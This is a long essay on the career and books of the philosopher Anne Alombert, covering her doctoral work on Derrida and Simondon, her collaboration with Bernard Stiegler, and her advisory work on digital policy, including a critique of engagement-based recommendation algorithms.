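# Anne Alombert: her career and books, from the circle of Bernard Stiegler to Université Paris 8

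## Education and the doctoral thesis on Derrida and Simondon

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher of technics (*la technique*), a term for human tools, machines and recording media as a whole. She teaches at Université Paris 8 and was a member of the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the French government on digital matters, from 2021 to 2025. The Maison Française d'Oxford, a research centre, says she studies the relations between life, technology, mind and societies, and the political challenges of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. Readers outside philosophy are more likely to know her for her short books and press articles on AI, in which she rejects the phrase "artificial intelligence". Many of the concepts she uses there come from an older debate, which she studied in her doctoral thesis on Jacques Derrida and Gilbert Simondon, two philosophers of the 1960s.

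### Training and teaching to 2019

Alombert studied at the École normale supérieure de Lyon, one of a few selective state schools that train researchers and teachers, and is an *agrégée* in philosophy, according to her Université Paris 8 staff profile, *Anne Alombert*. The *agrégation* is a national competitive examination in which candidates sit long written papers and then give oral lessons before a jury, which ranks them for a fixed number of teaching posts. The state uses it mainly to recruit secondary-school teachers, but many university philosophers also hold it. Candidates learn to explain set authors closely, and Alombert still does this in her scholarly work, where she usually develops her own positions on technology by commenting on other authors' texts.

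From 2015 to 2019 she taught at Université Paris Nanterre, where her courses, as listed by Université Paris 8, already combined biology and technics. She gave third-year tutorials on the concept of life in Henri Bergson, Sigmund Freud and Georges Canguilhem, and second-year tutorials on "technosciences and catastrophes" that included Derrida. She also lectured on life, technics and science in Bergson and Canguilhem. Canguilhem, a philosopher of biology and medicine, had argued that tools and machines continue the activity of living organisms and are more than applied science, an idea that underlies much of Alombert's later work. In 2019 she taught a seminar on the phenomenology of audiovisual and digital media at the Université de technologie de Compiègne, an engineering university north of Paris.

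Alombert wrote her thesis at Nanterre under François-David Sebbah (Conseil national du numérique, 2021), who works on the meeting point of her two subjects. In an exchange with the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, Sebbah listed twelve possible intersections between "French Thought" and the philosophy of technology; Nancy objected to the label. She defended the thesis, *Derrida et Simondon face aux questions de l'humain et de la technique*, in 2020 (national register of theses, 2020PA100085). Its subtitle places Simondon's ontogenesis and Derrida's grammatology in the "philosophical moment" of the 1960s, when French philosophers drew heavily on linguistics, anthropology and cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines), and many of them turned against humanism.

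ENS Éditions, the press of Alombert's former school, published her book *Penser l'humain et la technique : Simondon et Derrida après la métaphysique* in 2023. It has 346 pages and is free to read online.

### Simondon's ontogenesis and Derrida's grammatology

Simondon (1924–1989) defended his own thesis in 1958. Combes recalls in *Simondon. Individu et collectivité* that *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques*, a book on machines, was published that same year, while the main work on individuation came out in two volumes, in 1964 and 1989. For a long time, readers therefore knew him only as a "thinker of technics", although his larger ambition was to rebuild the theory of being.

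Simondon's central idea is ontogenesis, an account of how individuals come to be that does not take them as given. His favourite example is a crystal. A solution can hold more dissolved salt than is stable at its temperature and still remain liquid. If a tiny seed falls in, a crystal starts to grow, and each layer serves as the mould for the next. Before the seed fell in, the liquid contained stored energy but no crystal, even in miniature. The growth produces the crystal and its surroundings together. Simondon thought that philosophers since Aristotle had wrongly started with the finished individual and then looked for a principle to explain it, such as a form stamped on matter. He wanted to start with the process instead. On his account, this process never finishes in a living being, and mind and society are further stages of it.

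Derrida (1930–2004) began from writing. In 1962 he translated and introduced *The Origin of Geometry* by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. An example from that text offers a simple introduction to grammatology. If somebody proves a theorem and tells nobody, the proof is lost when they die. If they explain it aloud, people nearby can learn it. Once someone writes it down, strangers centuries later can find it, check it and build on it. Husserl had seen this, but Derrida drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that the theorem counts as a truth for anyone, at any time, because it can be written down, so writing cannot be a mere copy of a thought that was already complete in someone's head.

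In *De la grammatologie*, Derrida (1967) argued that Western metaphysics had always ranked writing below "full" speech, in which a speaker seems present to his own meaning. He called this preference logocentrism. He proposed grammatology, a study of writing and traces that does not treat speech or consciousness as coming first, and broadened "writing" to include any mark that can function without the person who made it.

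### Metaphysics and science

Alombert organises her comparison around three questions, beginning with metaphysics and its relation to the sciences. Simondon refuses to start philosophy from a ready-made individual, much as Derrida refuses to start it from a consciousness present to itself. They also meet a similar obstacle. For Simondon, nobody can know individuation in the ordinary way, as an object separate from the observer, because the observer's thinking is itself a case of individuation. For Derrida, a science of writing would depend on writing for its own objectivity, as geometry does, so it could never treat writing as a separate object. During her doctoral years, Alombert published an article on this parallel in the journal *Philosophique*. Its title presents ontogenesis and grammatology as two "attempts" to think at the limit of the sciences and of philosophy.

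Derrida and Simondon disagree deeply about vocabulary. Simondon builds a new theory of being from two concepts in physics, metastability and potential energy. In *Life and Technology*, Barthélémy calls this a "genetic encyclopaedism", an attempt to connect the branches of knowledge by following how their objects arise. Derrida distrusts Simondon's vocabulary because words such as "being", "origin" and "genesis" bring with them the metaphysics that Simondon wants to leave. A Derridean could fairly suspect that the state before individuation is one more lost origin. A Simondonian would reply that someone has to describe how crystals and animals form, and that scruples about words don't provide that description.

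Alombert sympathizes with that reply. *Des «fins de l'homme» à l'«invention de l'homme»* (Alombert, 2016) takes up Derrida's aim of transforming the language of metaphysics from within. She writes in the abstract that Derrida shows that grammatology is necessary but does not manage to produce it. In her view, the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, with whom she was then working, seems to carry the project on. A year later she published a 23-page article, *De la fin de la philosophie aux limites de la déconstruction* ("From the end of philosophy to the limits of deconstruction"; Alombert, 2017). Deconstruction is Derrida's method of showing that a text relies on what it ranks lowest.

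Derrida warned in 1967 that a science of writing might never see the light of day as such and under that name, because the idea of science belongs to the history he was questioning. By that standard, he did not fail to deliver one. Alombert's criticism is stronger if it means that a philosopher of technics needs an account of particular tools and media and of how each affects the people who use it, since *De la grammatologie* offers little of that.

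### The human and life

The second question concerns humanity, and how consciousness relates to life. Philosophers have often looked for the *propre de l'homme*, the trait unique to humans, such as reason, language or an awareness of death. Alombert returned to the subject several times before she finished the thesis. In 2019 she and Camille Chamois edited a volume on the notion of humanity in contemporary thought, and her chapter discusses Derrida alongside Simondon on what she calls the anthropological difference.

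Her 2016 article starts from Derrida's 1968 essay "Les fins de l'homme", which examines how Hegel, Husserl and Heidegger each tried to get away from humanism. According to Alombert, Derrida finds that all three remain centred on man because they keep the language of Western metaphysics. Heidegger is the clearest case. He replaced "man" with *Dasein*, the being for whom its own existence is a question, and refused to define it as a rational animal. But human beings are the only example of *Dasein* he describes, and he still says what is proper to it, so *Dasein* keeps the privilege that humanism gave to man.

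Simondon reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If living, thinking and social life are stages of one process, there is no separate human essence. He supposed that animals probably also enter situations in which they have to think, but less often than people do, because instinct solves more of their problems. The difference between humans and animals is then one of thresholds and frequency.

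Derrida also ties his argument to biology. The foreword to *Repenser la logique du vivant après Jacques Derrida* (2024), a collective volume to which Alombert contributed a chapter, refers to the discussion of cybernetics and the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan in *De la grammatologie*. Biologists had begun to speak of a "programme" in the cell, and Leroi-Gourhan had described evolution as a long process of externalisation, in which tools took over the work of hands and written signs later took over part of the work of memory. Derrida could therefore treat the trace as older than humanity, extending from genetic inheritance to the archive.

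Simondon and Derrida both put humans back among the living, but in different ways. Simondon describes a continuous development with thresholds. Derrida, in his late writings on animals, rejects a single border between "man" and "the animal" but is just as wary of continuity; he prefers to stress the many differences among species and between each of them and humans. Alombert concludes that reading the two together makes it possible to move beyond the oppositions between animality and humanity and between nature and culture. Both do seem to reject these oppositions, but it is less clear that their positive accounts fit together, because two authors can reject the same dualism and still disagree about what should replace it.

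### Technics and memory

The last of the three questions, on technics, also concerns memory and archives, and is the most directly relevant to Alombert's later writing on computers.

Simondon objected to a culture that treats machines as either dead matter or threatening strangers. In his view, a machine contains human gestures fixed in working structures, and someone who understands how it works enters into a relation with the people who invented it. He compared the memory of machines with that of living beings and found them different in kind. A recording device can keep any content in detail, without selecting. Human memory is poor at that, but a person's past experience becomes part of how they perceive new things. He concluded that the two should work together, each doing what the other cannot.

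Derrida would question the starting point of that comparison. In "Freud et la scène de l'écriture", a 1966 lecture, he discussed the child's writing pad that Freud had used as a model of the psyche. The pad is a wax slab under a sheet, and lifting the sheet clears the surface but leaves the marks in the wax. Freud considered the analogy imperfect because the pad cannot bring back by itself what it has stored. Derrida asked why a living memory should resemble a device, and answered that memory already works by inscription. In *Mal d'archive* (1995), he added that the means of archiving helps to determine what can be archived, and that psychoanalysis would have been different if Freud and his correspondents had used email.

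The two therefore agree that technics is part of being human from the start. Simondon distinguishes living from mechanical memory so that he can couple them, whereas Derrida finds something mechanical already within the living. This difference matters for machines that produce sentences. Using Simondon's distinction, one can say that a computer stores and combines without remembering anything. That claim is harder to defend if one accepts Derrida's argument, because he denies that there was ever a pure inner memory to contrast with the computer. Alombert draws on both to think about life, technics and mind without dualism, and so also gives up the opposition between nature and technics. In her later polemics, however, she relies on differences between people and automata, which brings her closer to Simondon.

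*La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon* (Alombert, 2024) is a selection of passages that Alombert prepared for a course. It includes a page from 1958 on which Simondon, writing about engineers' dreams of a thinking machine, says that the robot does not exist. He means the android, a double of man without any inner life, which he considers a mythical being. In his account, the man who wants to dominate others calls the android into being, hands his humanity over to it and then hides behind it.

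### How new the comparison was

In presenting the book, Alombert states that the works of Simondon and Derrida had never been studied together, although the two shared a period, a theoretical background and a set of problems. They did share a background, since both studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and the Hegel scholar Jean Hyppolite directed Simondon's thesis and agreed to direct one that Derrida never completed.

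The claim of novelty holds in a narrow sense. Earlier scholars had mostly studied the two philosophers separately. Ertugrul (2016), for instance, wrote a doctoral thesis at Strasbourg on Derrida and the problem of technics, with Sebbah on the jury. In Simondon scholarship, Barthélémy, in *La dérivation philosophique de l'homme et les enjeux de l'écologie humaine*, had already argued against opposing nature, culture and technics, without relying on Derrida. Alombert's general conclusion was therefore not new. She adds a sustained confrontation between the two philosophers, using each one's account to test the other's.

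Taken more broadly, the claim is too strong. Stiegler had combined Simondon and Derrida since the first volume of *La technique et le temps* in 1994, drawing on Simondon for the evolution of machines and Derrida for the trace, alongside Leroi-Gourhan. Other scholars had then debated whether this combination was faithful to Derrida. Stiegler was building his own philosophy rather than comparing the two for their own sake, which left room for a book like Alombert's. But she followed him in bringing the two together, and her 2016 article arrives at his concept of "neganthropology", the study of humans as beings who can resist the disorder they produce.

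His influence also helps to explain why the book ends by saying that its results are necessary for facing the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity alters the whole planet, and transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings by technical means. The argument against transhumanism follows fairly directly. If technics has shaped humans from the beginning, there is no finished human nature for engineers to upgrade or for their opponents to protect. This leaves open which techniques to adopt and who should decide. Simondon and Derrida give less help with those questions, and while Alombert wrote the thesis she was looking for help in a research programme on the northern edge of Paris.

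## Work with Bernard Stiegler and her account of his thought

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) led the research programme. He came to philosophy in prison, where he served a sentence for armed robbery from 1978 to 1983, according to Les presses du réel's *Bernard Stiegler*. Derrida became his mentor. Stiegler submitted *La faute d'Épiméthée* in 1993, and a year later it became the first volume of *La technique et le temps*, according to Moore's (2020) obituary. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association that campaigned for a different industrial policy on media and digital technology, and in 2006 he founded the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI) at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. He died on 5 August 2020. Alombert had taken part in many of his projects since 2013, according to the press release for *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* (Presses universitaires de France, 2025), so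 their collaboration overlapped with her doctorate.

### Organology, pharmacology and proletarianisation

Alombert takes three concepts from Stiegler, and satellite navigation can illustrate all of them.

In music, organology is the study of instruments. Stiegler extended the word to the study of living organs, technical organs and social organisations as things that change together. When someone drives with a navigation app, the first group includes the driver's eyes, memory and sense of direction. The second includes the phone, the satellites and the map database, and the third includes the firm that sells the app and the council that makes the traffic rules. Suppose the app starts sending commuters down a quiet street. This has effects that nobody could predict by examining the phone: residents complain, the council puts up a barrier, the firm corrects its map, and drivers who follow the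 screen never learn the street plan.

Pharmacology takes its name from *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king objects that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory. Derrida wrote a long essay on the word's double meaning in that dialogue, and Stiegler applied the idea to every technique. A navigation app is a remedy for a nurse who has to reach an unfamiliar address, but a poison if she still can't find the house without a signal after two years of visits. The app's design matters, because drivers learn very little when it shows only the next turn and can learn more when it shows the whole route and lets them correct the map.

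Proletarianisation is the name for the nurse's loss of knowledge. Marx described craftsmen whose skill had passed into machines. Stiegler thought that this loss of knowledge, more than low pay, makes someone a proletarian, so engineers and consumers can become proletarians as well as factory workers. The knowledge of the streets still exists, but in software the driver can neither inspect nor change.

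These concepts describe a mechanism, but only evidence can show where it operates. People have given up long division without much harm, and chess players still study the game although machines beat them. The *pharmakon* is also compatible with any outcome unless someone specifies beforehand which design should have which effect.

### Why she turned to Stiegler

Alombert gave her reasons in the 2016 article on "Les fins de l'homme", published in the Italian journal *Lo Sguardo*. She relies on a 1971 interview in which Derrida divided deconstruction into two phases. The first overturns a hierarchy, such as that of speech over writing, and the second must rearrange the whole set of concepts so that the old words can be used in new ways. In her view, Derrida completed only the first. She notes that thirty years after *De la grammatologie* he said he was still looking for the unheard-of "grammar"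 that would cross the old borders.

She finds the second phase in two of Stiegler's concepts. One is tertiary retention, which he added to Husserl's distinction between primary and secondary retention. Someone who hears a melody retains the note that has just sounded (primary retention) and can recall the melody the next day (secondary retention). A recording of it is a tertiary retention, a memory stored in a material object. Derrida had shown that perception and memory are never fully separate, but according to Alombert this left him unable to say how they differ. Stiegler can distinguish them again by describing how the recording connects them. The recording lets someone hear the same performance twice, and the second hearing differs from the first because the listener now remembers the tune.

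The other concept is epiphylogenesis, the preservation of individual experience in technical objects. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes are passed on. A flint tool preserves some of its maker's gestures, so later generations can learn from a past they never lived through and can change what they inherit. Alombert adds that the human mind and its tools formed each other, rather than a complete mind existing first and then expressing itself in tools. Stiegler describes this with an idea borrowed from Simondon, transduction, which is a relation that produces the things it relates.

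In a footnote, however, Alombert reports that Derrida later said *De la grammatologie* aimed to show that any philosophy called grammatology would be absurd in principle. If so, Stiegler is using Derrida's ideas for a project of his own.

### The dispute over Stiegler's reading of Derrida

Critics had been saying something similar for years. They focus on *différance*, a word Derrida coined for how anything has meaning only by differing from other things and deferring to them. Stiegler thought Derrida used the term inconsistently, sometimes for the whole history of life and sometimes for the moment when living beings begin to record themselves in non-living matter.

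Roberts, in *Stiegler Reading Derrida*, denies any inconsistency. DNA already ties an organism to its dead ancestors, so life was bound up with the non-living long before anyone made a tool. Roberts thinks that Stiegler misses this because he equates the non-living with inorganic objects, and that Stiegler then restores the old border between nature, where what individuals learn is lost, and culture, where it is preserved. Roberts quotes Richard Beardsworth, who is more sympathetic to Stiegler but also sees a risk that the account will leave out biological life before humans.

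The philosopher Geoffrey Bennington raised a different objection, that Stiegler treats technics both as a condition of all knowledge and as something whose history we can know. Roberts asks how anyone could have a theory of technics if technics makes theory possible. Derrida had made much the same point to Stiegler in *Échographies*, their book of interviews, when he said that whatever makes things intelligible is not itself intelligible.

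*Life and the Technical Transformation of Différance* (2016), an article in the journal *Derrida Today*, also defends Stiegler, quoting his statement that *différance* exists before humans as well as after them. It argues that Simondon's theory lets him distinguish stages within one process without cutting humans off from life, but sets aside whether he reads Derrida faithfully. Lamy-Rested (2022) credits Stiegler as the first distinguished critic to recognise that deconstruction is also a philosophy of technics, but finds that philosophy already in Derrida's earliest writings, where life, not man, produces technical objects.

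Alombert does not discuss Bennington, Beardsworth or Roberts in the 2016 article, but she does answer the charge about nature and culture. She calls technical life a *différance* within *différance*, a new stage of something that all living things share, and denies that technics is unique to humans. This is close to the defence in *Derrida Today*, where in 2020 she published her own article on the move from Derrida's deconstruction to Stiegler's organology. She does not answer Bennington in the 2016 article, although an answer seems available. Linguists use language to study language, and historians of printing publish printed books, but neither group claims to stand outside what it studies.

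I think the critics have the stronger argument about how to interpret Derrida. But organology can still be sound despite a misreading of Derrida if it describes tools and their users well, and Stiegler wanted to test it on a real place.

### Plaine Commune

Plaine Commune is a group of nine towns in Seine-Saint-Denis, north of Paris. On 5 May 2016, three members of the government, including Emmanuel Macron, put its president, Patrick Braouezec, in charge of a pilot "contributory learning territory" (*territoire apprenant contributif*). IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2016* (2017) sets out the plan, which was meant to last ten years. Ars Industrialis, IRI and the Maison des sciences de l'homme Paris Nord, a social science research centre, had proposed it. The telecoms company Orange and the software company Dassault Systèmes were founding partners of the research chair that would carry it out.

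The main proposal was a contributory income. Automation saves working time, and the planners wanted to return some of that time to residents as paid time for learning. They distinguished this from a basic income because recipients would have to use what they learned in periods of employment on approved projects. Their model was the French scheme for performing artists and technicians, who can draw benefits between contracts if they have worked enough hours. The plan also included a new kind of online platform where residents would discuss and interpret data together instead of leaving this to algorithms.

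Stiegler had already argued for contributory research in a 2014 report on education, as a member of the Conseil national du numérique. The council recommended funding 500 doctoral theses of this kind across France. Plaine Commune was supposed to show how such theses might work.

Alombert's best-documented task was interviewing. Javary (2016), in *Synthèse de l'enquête préparatoire*, lists her as one of the interviewers for the preparatory survey. The first round, from February to June 2016, consisted of sixteen interviews, with:

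- six directors of associations
- four local government officials
- two elected politicians
- two sociologists
- one company director
- one collective of architects and planners

The interviewers started by presenting the project and its main concepts, and they were also looking for partners, so the enthusiasm they heard is weak evidence of local demand. Nobody on the list was included simply as a resident.

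The factual answers are more useful. A local business agency received 305 would-be founders in 2015, and 67 businesses were created that year. Its director wondered what would become of the people the market excluded. A building contractor estimated that local people had taken about 6,000 of the area's 60,000 newer jobs over ten years, but few of those hired were unskilled. These answers support the view that ordinary employment was failing many residents.

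In another interview, an architect who ran a shared arts and work space in Saint-Denis said that it depended on everybody contributing. It had since hired fourteen employees, but its budget did not always cover what they were entitled to, and it had once paid their wages two weeks late. The proposed contributory economy would face the same problem on a larger scale, because people who depend on an income need it on time.

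In May 2017, the Chaire de recherche contributive's *Appel à candidatures doctorales transdisciplinaires* (2017) invited applications for funded theses in all disciplines. But according to IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2017* (2018), the chair did not receive the public funding for its doctoral work, and the research continued in 2018 under other projects.

The programme then relied on workshops. In the best known, parents, childcare staff and researchers met at a mother-and-child clinic in Saint-Denis to discuss young children's use of screens. In another, school pupils used a building game similar to Minecraft to redesign parts of their neighbourhood. IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2019* (2020) describes a method in which workshops follow a field survey, and participants help decide how to measure the value of what they learn. Labelling schemes and new accounting methods come later.

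Stiegler called the territory a laboratory for a new economic model and said that it was gradually inventing itself. The economic part seems to have moved more slowly than the workshops. The criteria for approving employers were still undefined in 2016, and agreeing on indicators was still one of the steps in 2019. IRI's *Rapport d'activités 2025* still lists the programme, including certification by indicators. The pilot was meant to test whether a contributory income would work, and a workshop can help the people who attend it without answering that question.

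Université Paris 8 says that Alombert helped to design and develop the programme from 2016 to 2020 within Ars Industrialis. IRI's 2016 report lists her among the association's members who worked on the survey. Neither source describes her as an IRI employee, and both connect her with the institute through the association and its joint project.

### The Internation collective and *Bifurquer*

Stiegler also wanted places like Plaine Commune to cooperate internationally. He called this the "internation", a term from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who used it after the First World War for nations that cooperate without merging. A collective of researchers formed around the idea and presented its proposals in Geneva in January 2020, a century after the League of Nations began its work.

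Their book, *Bifurquer : il n'y a pas d'alternative*, came out in June 2020. Stiegler wrote it with about two dozen collaborators, including Alombert, according to *Mécréance and the exhaustion of certainty*, an article by another member of the collective. A bifurcation is a point at which a system can take a new course. The subtitle, "there is no alternative", is Margaret Thatcher's slogan, used here against the economic policies she defended with it.

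The argument starts from entropy, which in physics is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unavailable for work. In an isolated system it never decreases. Living things stay organised by taking in energy and giving off heat and waste, so they limit disorder locally and temporarily while adding to it elsewhere. Humans also rely on tools, which they do not know how to use by instinct, so they need knowledge and have to keep passing it on.

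Alombert had already explained this step in 2016, through Stiegler's reply to Claude Lévi-Strauss. At the end of *Tristes tropiques*, Lévi-Strauss suggested renaming anthropology "entropology", because human societies seemed only to speed up the breakdown of order. Stiegler answered that the tools behind this breakdown can also help people create new institutions and ways of living. The outcome depends on whether a society has time to learn to use a new technique before the next one arrives.

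*Bifurquer* uses this to criticise the economy. Industrial production rewards standardisation and calculation, and the authors argue that it destroys both ecosystems and local knowledge. They draw on Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who argued that economics ignored entropy. They propose rewarding activities that maintain diversity and knowledge, trying this out in particular territories and letting those territories learn from one another.

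The weak point is the use of the word "entropy" for physical, biological and social losses alike. Physicists can measure entropy in joules per kelvin, but there is no comparable unit for the loss of a language or a craft. The different kinds of loss also don't always occur together. A mass-produced solar panel is highly standardised, yet it may save more fossil fuel than a revived local craft would. The book's policies therefore need separate ecological and social justifications, and physics can't supply both. Alombert later used the plural in the title of an article, "A conceptual history of entropies" (2024).

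Université Paris 8 and her publisher both list Alombert as a co-author of *Bifurquer*, with Stiegler and the collective, but neither credits her with particular chapters, so it is hard to say how much of the book is hers. Her role as an interpreter of the project is clearer, since in 2021 she and the philosopher Michał Krzykawski published a vocabulary of the internation as an introduction to Stiegler's concepts.

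### Stiegler's legacy and *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler*

Stiegler died two months after *Bifurquer* came out. In 2021, Alombert edited a volume in his honour, *Prendre soin de l'informatique et des générations*, with Victor Chaix, the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil and IRI's Vincent Puig. The title adapts that of Stiegler's 2008 book on young people and the media. Her chapter proposes an "organology of the mind" for a time when the pandemic had moved much of ordinary life onto screens.

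Since 2020 she has also belonged to Organoesis, a research collective that continues this line of work. She has run or taken part in online seminars on *Bifurquer*, on attention and screens, and on the "Entropocene", Stiegler's name for the Anthropocene as an age of growing entropy. With Krzykawski and Laurent Maronneau, she edited a double issue of the journal *Le Portique* in Stiegler's memory.

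Much of this work involves explaining a difficult author. In Rhuthmos' *Bernard Stiegler*, Alexandre Moatti criticises Stiegler's jargon and quotes a sentence that defines thought using "idiolectal" processes, "hypomnesic" traces and two mentions of "circuits of transindividuation". Readers who give up because of this language miss Stiegler's argument about tools and memory.

*Penser avec Bernard Stiegler*, which the Presses universitaires de France published in April 2025, is Alombert's fullest account of Stiegler's thought. The 392-page book presents him as a philosopher who held that changes in recording media, from cave paintings to digital industries, also transform minds and societies. Thinking "with" him means applying his concepts to present problems, including artificial intelligence, as well as explaining them. The first of the book's five parts follows his work through three periods.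 The others cover memory and technics, media from writing to digital technology, political economy, and neganthropology.

The Simondon scholar Jean-Hugues Barthélémy, who had contributed to the *Portique* issue, reviewed the book in the *Revue philosophique* (2026). He praises its teaching and calls the presentation of the later parts exemplary in its clarity, but objects that Alombert repeatedly declines to enter the deeper philosophical debates, such as Stiegler's with Heidegger. The part on memory and technics is particularly short, and he finds that she barely explores the three volumes of *La technique et le temps*. That is a serious gap in an introduction to Stiegler, because his later politics depends on the arguments in those volumes.

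Barthélémy's other objection, that Alombert wrongly makes Simondon an heir of Heidegger when only Derrida was one, also applies to *Penser l'humain et la technique*. The objection has some force, because Simondon built his theory largely from physics and biology. It weakens her comparison of Simondon and Derrida less, since the comparison can hold if they reached similar problems by different routes.

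His broadest complaint is that the book serves Stiegler's political and economic aims at the expense of his theoretical ambition. That emphasis fits Alombert's own career, since when the book appeared she had spent four years on the council where Stiegler had once argued for contributory research.

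## Paris 8 and the Conseil national du numérique, 2021 to 2025

Alombert was teaching at the Université catholique de Lille when the Prime Minister appointed her to the Conseil national du numérique in February 2021. She spent one academic year at Lille, where she belonged to a research chair in "ethics, technology and transhumanisms". Université Paris 8 lists the courses she taught at Lille: an introduction to philosophy for communication students, a seminar on the ethics of digital technology and AI for a master's in digital publishing, and classes on art and media theory at Pôle 3D, a school of animation and video games. None of these courses was for philosophy students.

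In the Conseil national du numérique's press kit, Alombert made Stiegler's pharmacological argument without using the word "pharmakon". She wrote that digital technologies bring risks of automation and disruption, but can also lead to new collective practices if people think about them and steer them.

### Posts at Paris 8

Later in 2021 she moved to Paris 8 as *maîtresse de conférences*, a permanent post, in contemporary French philosophy, and until 2025 she helped run the undergraduate philosophy degree. Her seminars moved gradually towards AI. She taught Bergson and Freud on morality and technical progress in 2021–2022, Hannah Arendt and Simondon the following year, and how to "deconstruct" artificial intelligence in 2024–2025. For 2025–2026 she chose the second volume of Stiegler's *La technique et le temps*, one of the books that Barthélémy thought she had neglected.

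In 2023 she also became deputy director of ArTeC, a graduate school for research on the arts and technology, where she teaches a master's seminar on the "ecology of techniques". Since 2025 she has co-directed a programme on how AI affects research and creation, as part of the HERMES project.

By 2026 she had stopped helping to run the philosophy degree, and her term at ArTeC ends that year. She keeps her teaching post, which the Maison Française d'Oxford translates as associate professor, and HERMES continues until 2028.

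### What the council was

The Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) was created in 2011. According to CNNum's *Les orientations du conseil national du numérique* (2022), it had sixteen members appointed by the Prime Minister for two years and four members of parliament chosen by the presidents of the two chambers. It was independent but attached to the minister for digital affairs. As a purely advisory body, it could hold hearings and publish proposals, but the government was free to ignore them.

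Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles and the entrepreneur Gilles Babinet co-chaired the Conseil. Alombert's colleagues there included the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, the linguist Justine Cassell, the computer scientist Gilles Dowek, the economist Joëlle Toledano, and several lawyers and business people.

Alombert lists three texts as her work for the council, apart from a short 2023 piece on ChatGPT. Two are collective reports, so they are weaker evidence of her own views than the third, which she signed alone.

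### Knowledge, and the history of technology

The first is CNNum's *Pour un numérique au service des savoirs* (2021), which Alombert prepared with Cassell, Tisseron and another member, Olga Kokshagina. They argue that information becomes knowledge only after someone has sorted it and peers with shared standards have criticised and interpreted it. Universities took on much of this work in the nineteenth century, when printed books and newspapers were multiplying. Today, a few companies do much of the sorting. Google, for example, ranks a site largely by how many other sites link to it, and most users don't know this.

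The authors make two complaints about social networks that do not fit together well. They say that algorithms enclose people in "filter bubbles", where they see only what matches their past behaviour, and also that everyone gets whatever is already most popular. Filter bubbles should make people's feeds more different, while promoting popular content should make them more alike. Both can happen on the same platform, but they call for different remedies, and the authors do not measure either effect.

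They are more cautious about attention, saying that researchers have not settled how screens affect the mind. They cite Maryanne Wolf, who fears that people who skim on screens are losing the ability to read deeply, and Daphné Bavelier, who has found that some video games improve players' visual and cognitive skills.

Their remedies include tools that let people annotate texts and videos together, and more contributory research. They recommend trying the Plaine Commune method in other places, but give no results from Plaine Commune itself.

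They also want schools to teach a "digital culture", drawing on Simondon, who thought that pupils should take machines apart, put them back together and learn how people had invented them. Alombert developed this idea in *Interview Anne Alombert (CNNUM)*, from 2022. She accepts that pupils may need to learn some programming, but says that this is not the real question. In her view, digital devices spread before people had time to learn about them, so people adapt to devices they cannot criticise. Someone who knows how the web has changed over thirty years can see that today's platforms were one possibility among several, and can start to imagine others. She also thinks that pupils need to learn how to repair a phone to be able to think about its environmental impact.

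Alombert asks why schools do not teach the history of technology, although since 2019 the digital science course in the first year of the *lycée* has included short historical outlines of the internet and the web. Her proposal would go much further, and could plausibly help. But knowing the history of television has not obviously changed what people watch, and the 2021 paper itself calls for more studies on this point.

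The interviewer also asked how teachers could stay impartial on such a political subject. Alombert replied that they need only give pupils the means to analyse the technology around them, and do not have to take sides. That is harder than it sounds, because her own argument for the lessons relies on the claim that the dominant platforms harm young people's mental health, which a teacher would have to present as disputed.

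The council adopted the idea. In March 2022 it published eighteen proposals, and the first was to teach the history of science and technology at school.

### The attention report and *Civilisation numérique*

The second text, on the attention economy, came out in January 2022. A platform that lives on advertising earns more the longer people stay, so it has a reason to design its service to keep them there. The council proposed twelve measures. Its list of March 2022 gives the main lines:

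- a "right to settings", so that users decide how a network displays posts
- penalties for designs that capture attention or force consent
- compulsory interoperability, which would let people on one service communicate with people on another
- support for research on alternative networks

A month later, the council summed up its first year in *Civilisation numérique. Ouvrons le débat !*, a 120-page book signed by all twenty members. It covers knowledge, attention, false information, democracy and digital money. The council's press releases give the wrong year. CNNum's *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît* (2021) is dated 13 January 2021, and the release for the book, CNNum (2021), is dated 15 February 2021, but both should read 2022. The book's release looks back on a year of work by members who had only just taken office in February 2021, and it mentions the 2022 presidential campaign, then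 under way.

### Recommendation by citizens

Alombert's own note came two years later, on 28 March 2024. Najat Vallaud-Belkacem, a former education minister, had just proposed rationing internet data, and a town in Seine-et-Marne had voted to limit phone use in public places. In *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (Alombert, 2024), she objects that such measures restrict users before anyone has tried to restrict the platforms.

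She blames automatic recommendation in particular. People explored the early web by following links, but on a social network an algorithm selects what they see next, favouring whatever has produced the most clicks, comments and viewing time. Anyone can still publish, but a few companies decide what becomes visible, using criteria they keep secret.

Some of her evidence supports this only weakly. She cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for the claim that ten publishers account for 69% of climate-sceptic content on social networks. That figure measures how concentrated the content is, but doesn't show that recommendation caused the concentration. She also cites Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used data from 87 million Facebook users to help Donald Trump's 2016 campaign influence undecided voters. But that was targeted advertising, which a different recommendation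 algorithm would not have prevented. The thousands of fake Twitter accounts that Éric Zemmour's team created in the 2022 French election are a better example, since fake accounts can raise a post's engagement and so lead the algorithm to spread it further.

Alombert expects generative AI to make all this worse. She writes that models that predict probable sequences cannot produce anything original. This is too strong, as she half admits a few lines later when she mentions the surprising moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players. Her proposal does not depend on this claim, because fake accounts and false news are easy to produce, and that is enough of a reason to stop counting clicks.

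In Alombert's proposed system, people who had watched a video would evaluate it by criteria their group had agreed on, such as clarity, reliability and the importance of the subject, and an algorithm would base its recommendations on those evaluations instead of on clicks. Suppose two million people click on an angry, misleading monologue about flooding, while 400 people watch a hydrologist's clear explanation posted the same day. An algorithm designed to maximise engagement will promote the monologue. Under Alombert's system, the hydrologist's video could reach a large audience even though few people had seen it.

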